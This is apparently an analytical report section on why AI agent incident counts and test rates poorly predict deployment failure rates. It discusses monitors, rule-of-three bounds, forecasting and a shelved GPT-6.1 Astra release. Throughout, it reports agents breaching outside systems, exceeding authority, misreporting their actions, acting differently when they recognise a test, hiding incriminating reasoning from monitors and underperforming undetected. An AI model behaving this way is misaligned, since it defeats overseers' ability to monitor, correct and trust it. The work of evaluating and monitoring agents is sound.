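OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the July breach. It extended this monitoring afterwards, which may explain the much faster alert in September. Stopping the run still took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows staff to rule out a false alarm in the most severe cases, though it may not have classed this alert as one of those. The comparison also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, however long they have lasted.

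### Why incidents don't give failure rates

Incidents become public when somebody notices them and decides to disclose them. AISI found its case because security staff spotted an unusual data transfer, and it is now checking past tests for cases it may have missed. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically. Until they do, a company with many known incidents may have worse agents, better monitoring or more willingness to publish.

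Reports often omit exposure too, meaning the number of agents or sessions in which an incident could have occurred. METR mentions tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were at most about 12% of them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions or failures for the long-horizon model. "No serious circumvention" in several weeks could mean none in 100 sessions or none in 100,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate per session would be 3% in the first case and 0.003% in the second.

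Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Judging how strong a warning the June alert was requires knowing how many similar alerts were not followed by a breach. One breach per 200 such alerts would imply a 0.5% risk for each alert, while one per two would imply 50%.

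OpenAI's claim about its monitors has the same weakness. The company says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it improved the monitors used in its reviews after learning what the agents had done, so their success on this incident partly reflects that knowledge. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' developers hadn't seen, mixed with many harmless runs to count the false alarms.

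### Agents that recognise a test

Every laboratory measure relies on the agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. Suppose an agent oversteps its permission in 2% of tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of test tasks. The tester will measure a rate of 0.2%, and more runs won't correct the error. If she sees no failures in 1,000 runs, only about 100 of those runs are evidence of how the agent behaves at work, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3% instead of 0.3%.

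All four measures can be distorted if an agent recognises that it is being tested. The agent might ask for approval more often than it would in deployment, which changes its intervention rate. Its confidence may be accurate only on familiar benchmark tasks. It can act consistently across five runs because it recognised the test in all five. In a recovery test, the artificial fault may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

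The distortion can also make an agent look less safe. The agents in the Hugging Face case knew they were taking a test, and their beliefs about the scoring drove much of the attack. Most already had the right answer but thought the scoring software would reject it because of how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's software didn't check. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents in its 122 runs believed the people they contacted were fictional. An agent that thinks nothing in a test is real may do things it wouldn't do to a customer, in which case the test overstates the risk.

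Testers can search an agent's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but finding none is becoming weaker evidence that it has not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also underperform undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do.

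### Test rates and rates after release

Building a test from real work can make it harder to recognise as a test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this result on the day it announced the release, so there was not yet a rate from customers' use to compare it with.

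By contrast, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs in AISI's simulated security challenges, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Sometimes it did so after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI notes that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the results.

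Both results can be right, because ordinary programming gives an agent much less reason to attack anything than a security challenge does. But the number of flags also depends on the monitor. Suppose each model misbehaves seriously in 125 tasks, and the monitor catches 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's. Sol would get 100 flags and Astra 50, although they misbehaved equally often. Since Astra is harder to monitor, OpenAI would need to audit a sample of unflagged tasks to rule out such a difference in detection. OpenAI's other tests do support its view that Astra respects limits better than Sol.

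How often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on the setting. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A rate measured under customer conditions would therefore have been a poor forecast for OpenAI's own laboratory, where the breach happened, and vice versa.

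The mix of tasks matters as well, but a forecaster can correct for it. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of impossible tasks and 0.2% of the others. If 22% of the test tasks are impossible, the average is about 2.4%. If only 1% of customers' tasks are, the forecast for deployment is:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

That forecast is one-eighth of the test average. It depends on knowing how often customers ask for something impossible, and it assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and deployment.

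To check such a forecast, the developer has to write it down before release and count the same events in the same way afterwards. If the forecast is 2 serious events per 10,000 tasks, the first 50,000 tasks should produce about 10. Chance alone could make that anywhere from 4 to 17, so 12 events would fit the forecast and 25 would not. The count should come from an audited sample of all tasks. If it comes from a monitor that misses half the events, a forecast of half the true rate will look accurate.

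### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October because of how it behaved in internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

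Jain also said that the model was less likely to ease off when a task got difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. The persistence would have improved the model's score on a measure of completion rate, as it would have for the long-horizon model.

The decision shows that OpenAI took the measure seriously enough to give up a launch. Customers never used the model, so there is no record of harm to compare with the scores and no way to tell from this case whether the measure was right. The press accounts don't include the scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

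Shelving the models that do worst on a test also makes it harder to study how well the test predicts harm in deployment. Suppose a company's models take unauthorised actions in 0.1% to 10% of test tasks, and it releases only those below 1%. Researchers can then compare harm only among models that scored between 0.1% and 1%, where chance and differences in customers' work may easily hide a real relationship between score and harm. Medical and hiring tests have the same problem when nobody observes the people they screen out. A developer could learn more from a small, closely monitored trial of a model that narrowly failed its standard, with the expected rate of unauthorised actions written down first, but it would be accepting extra risk.
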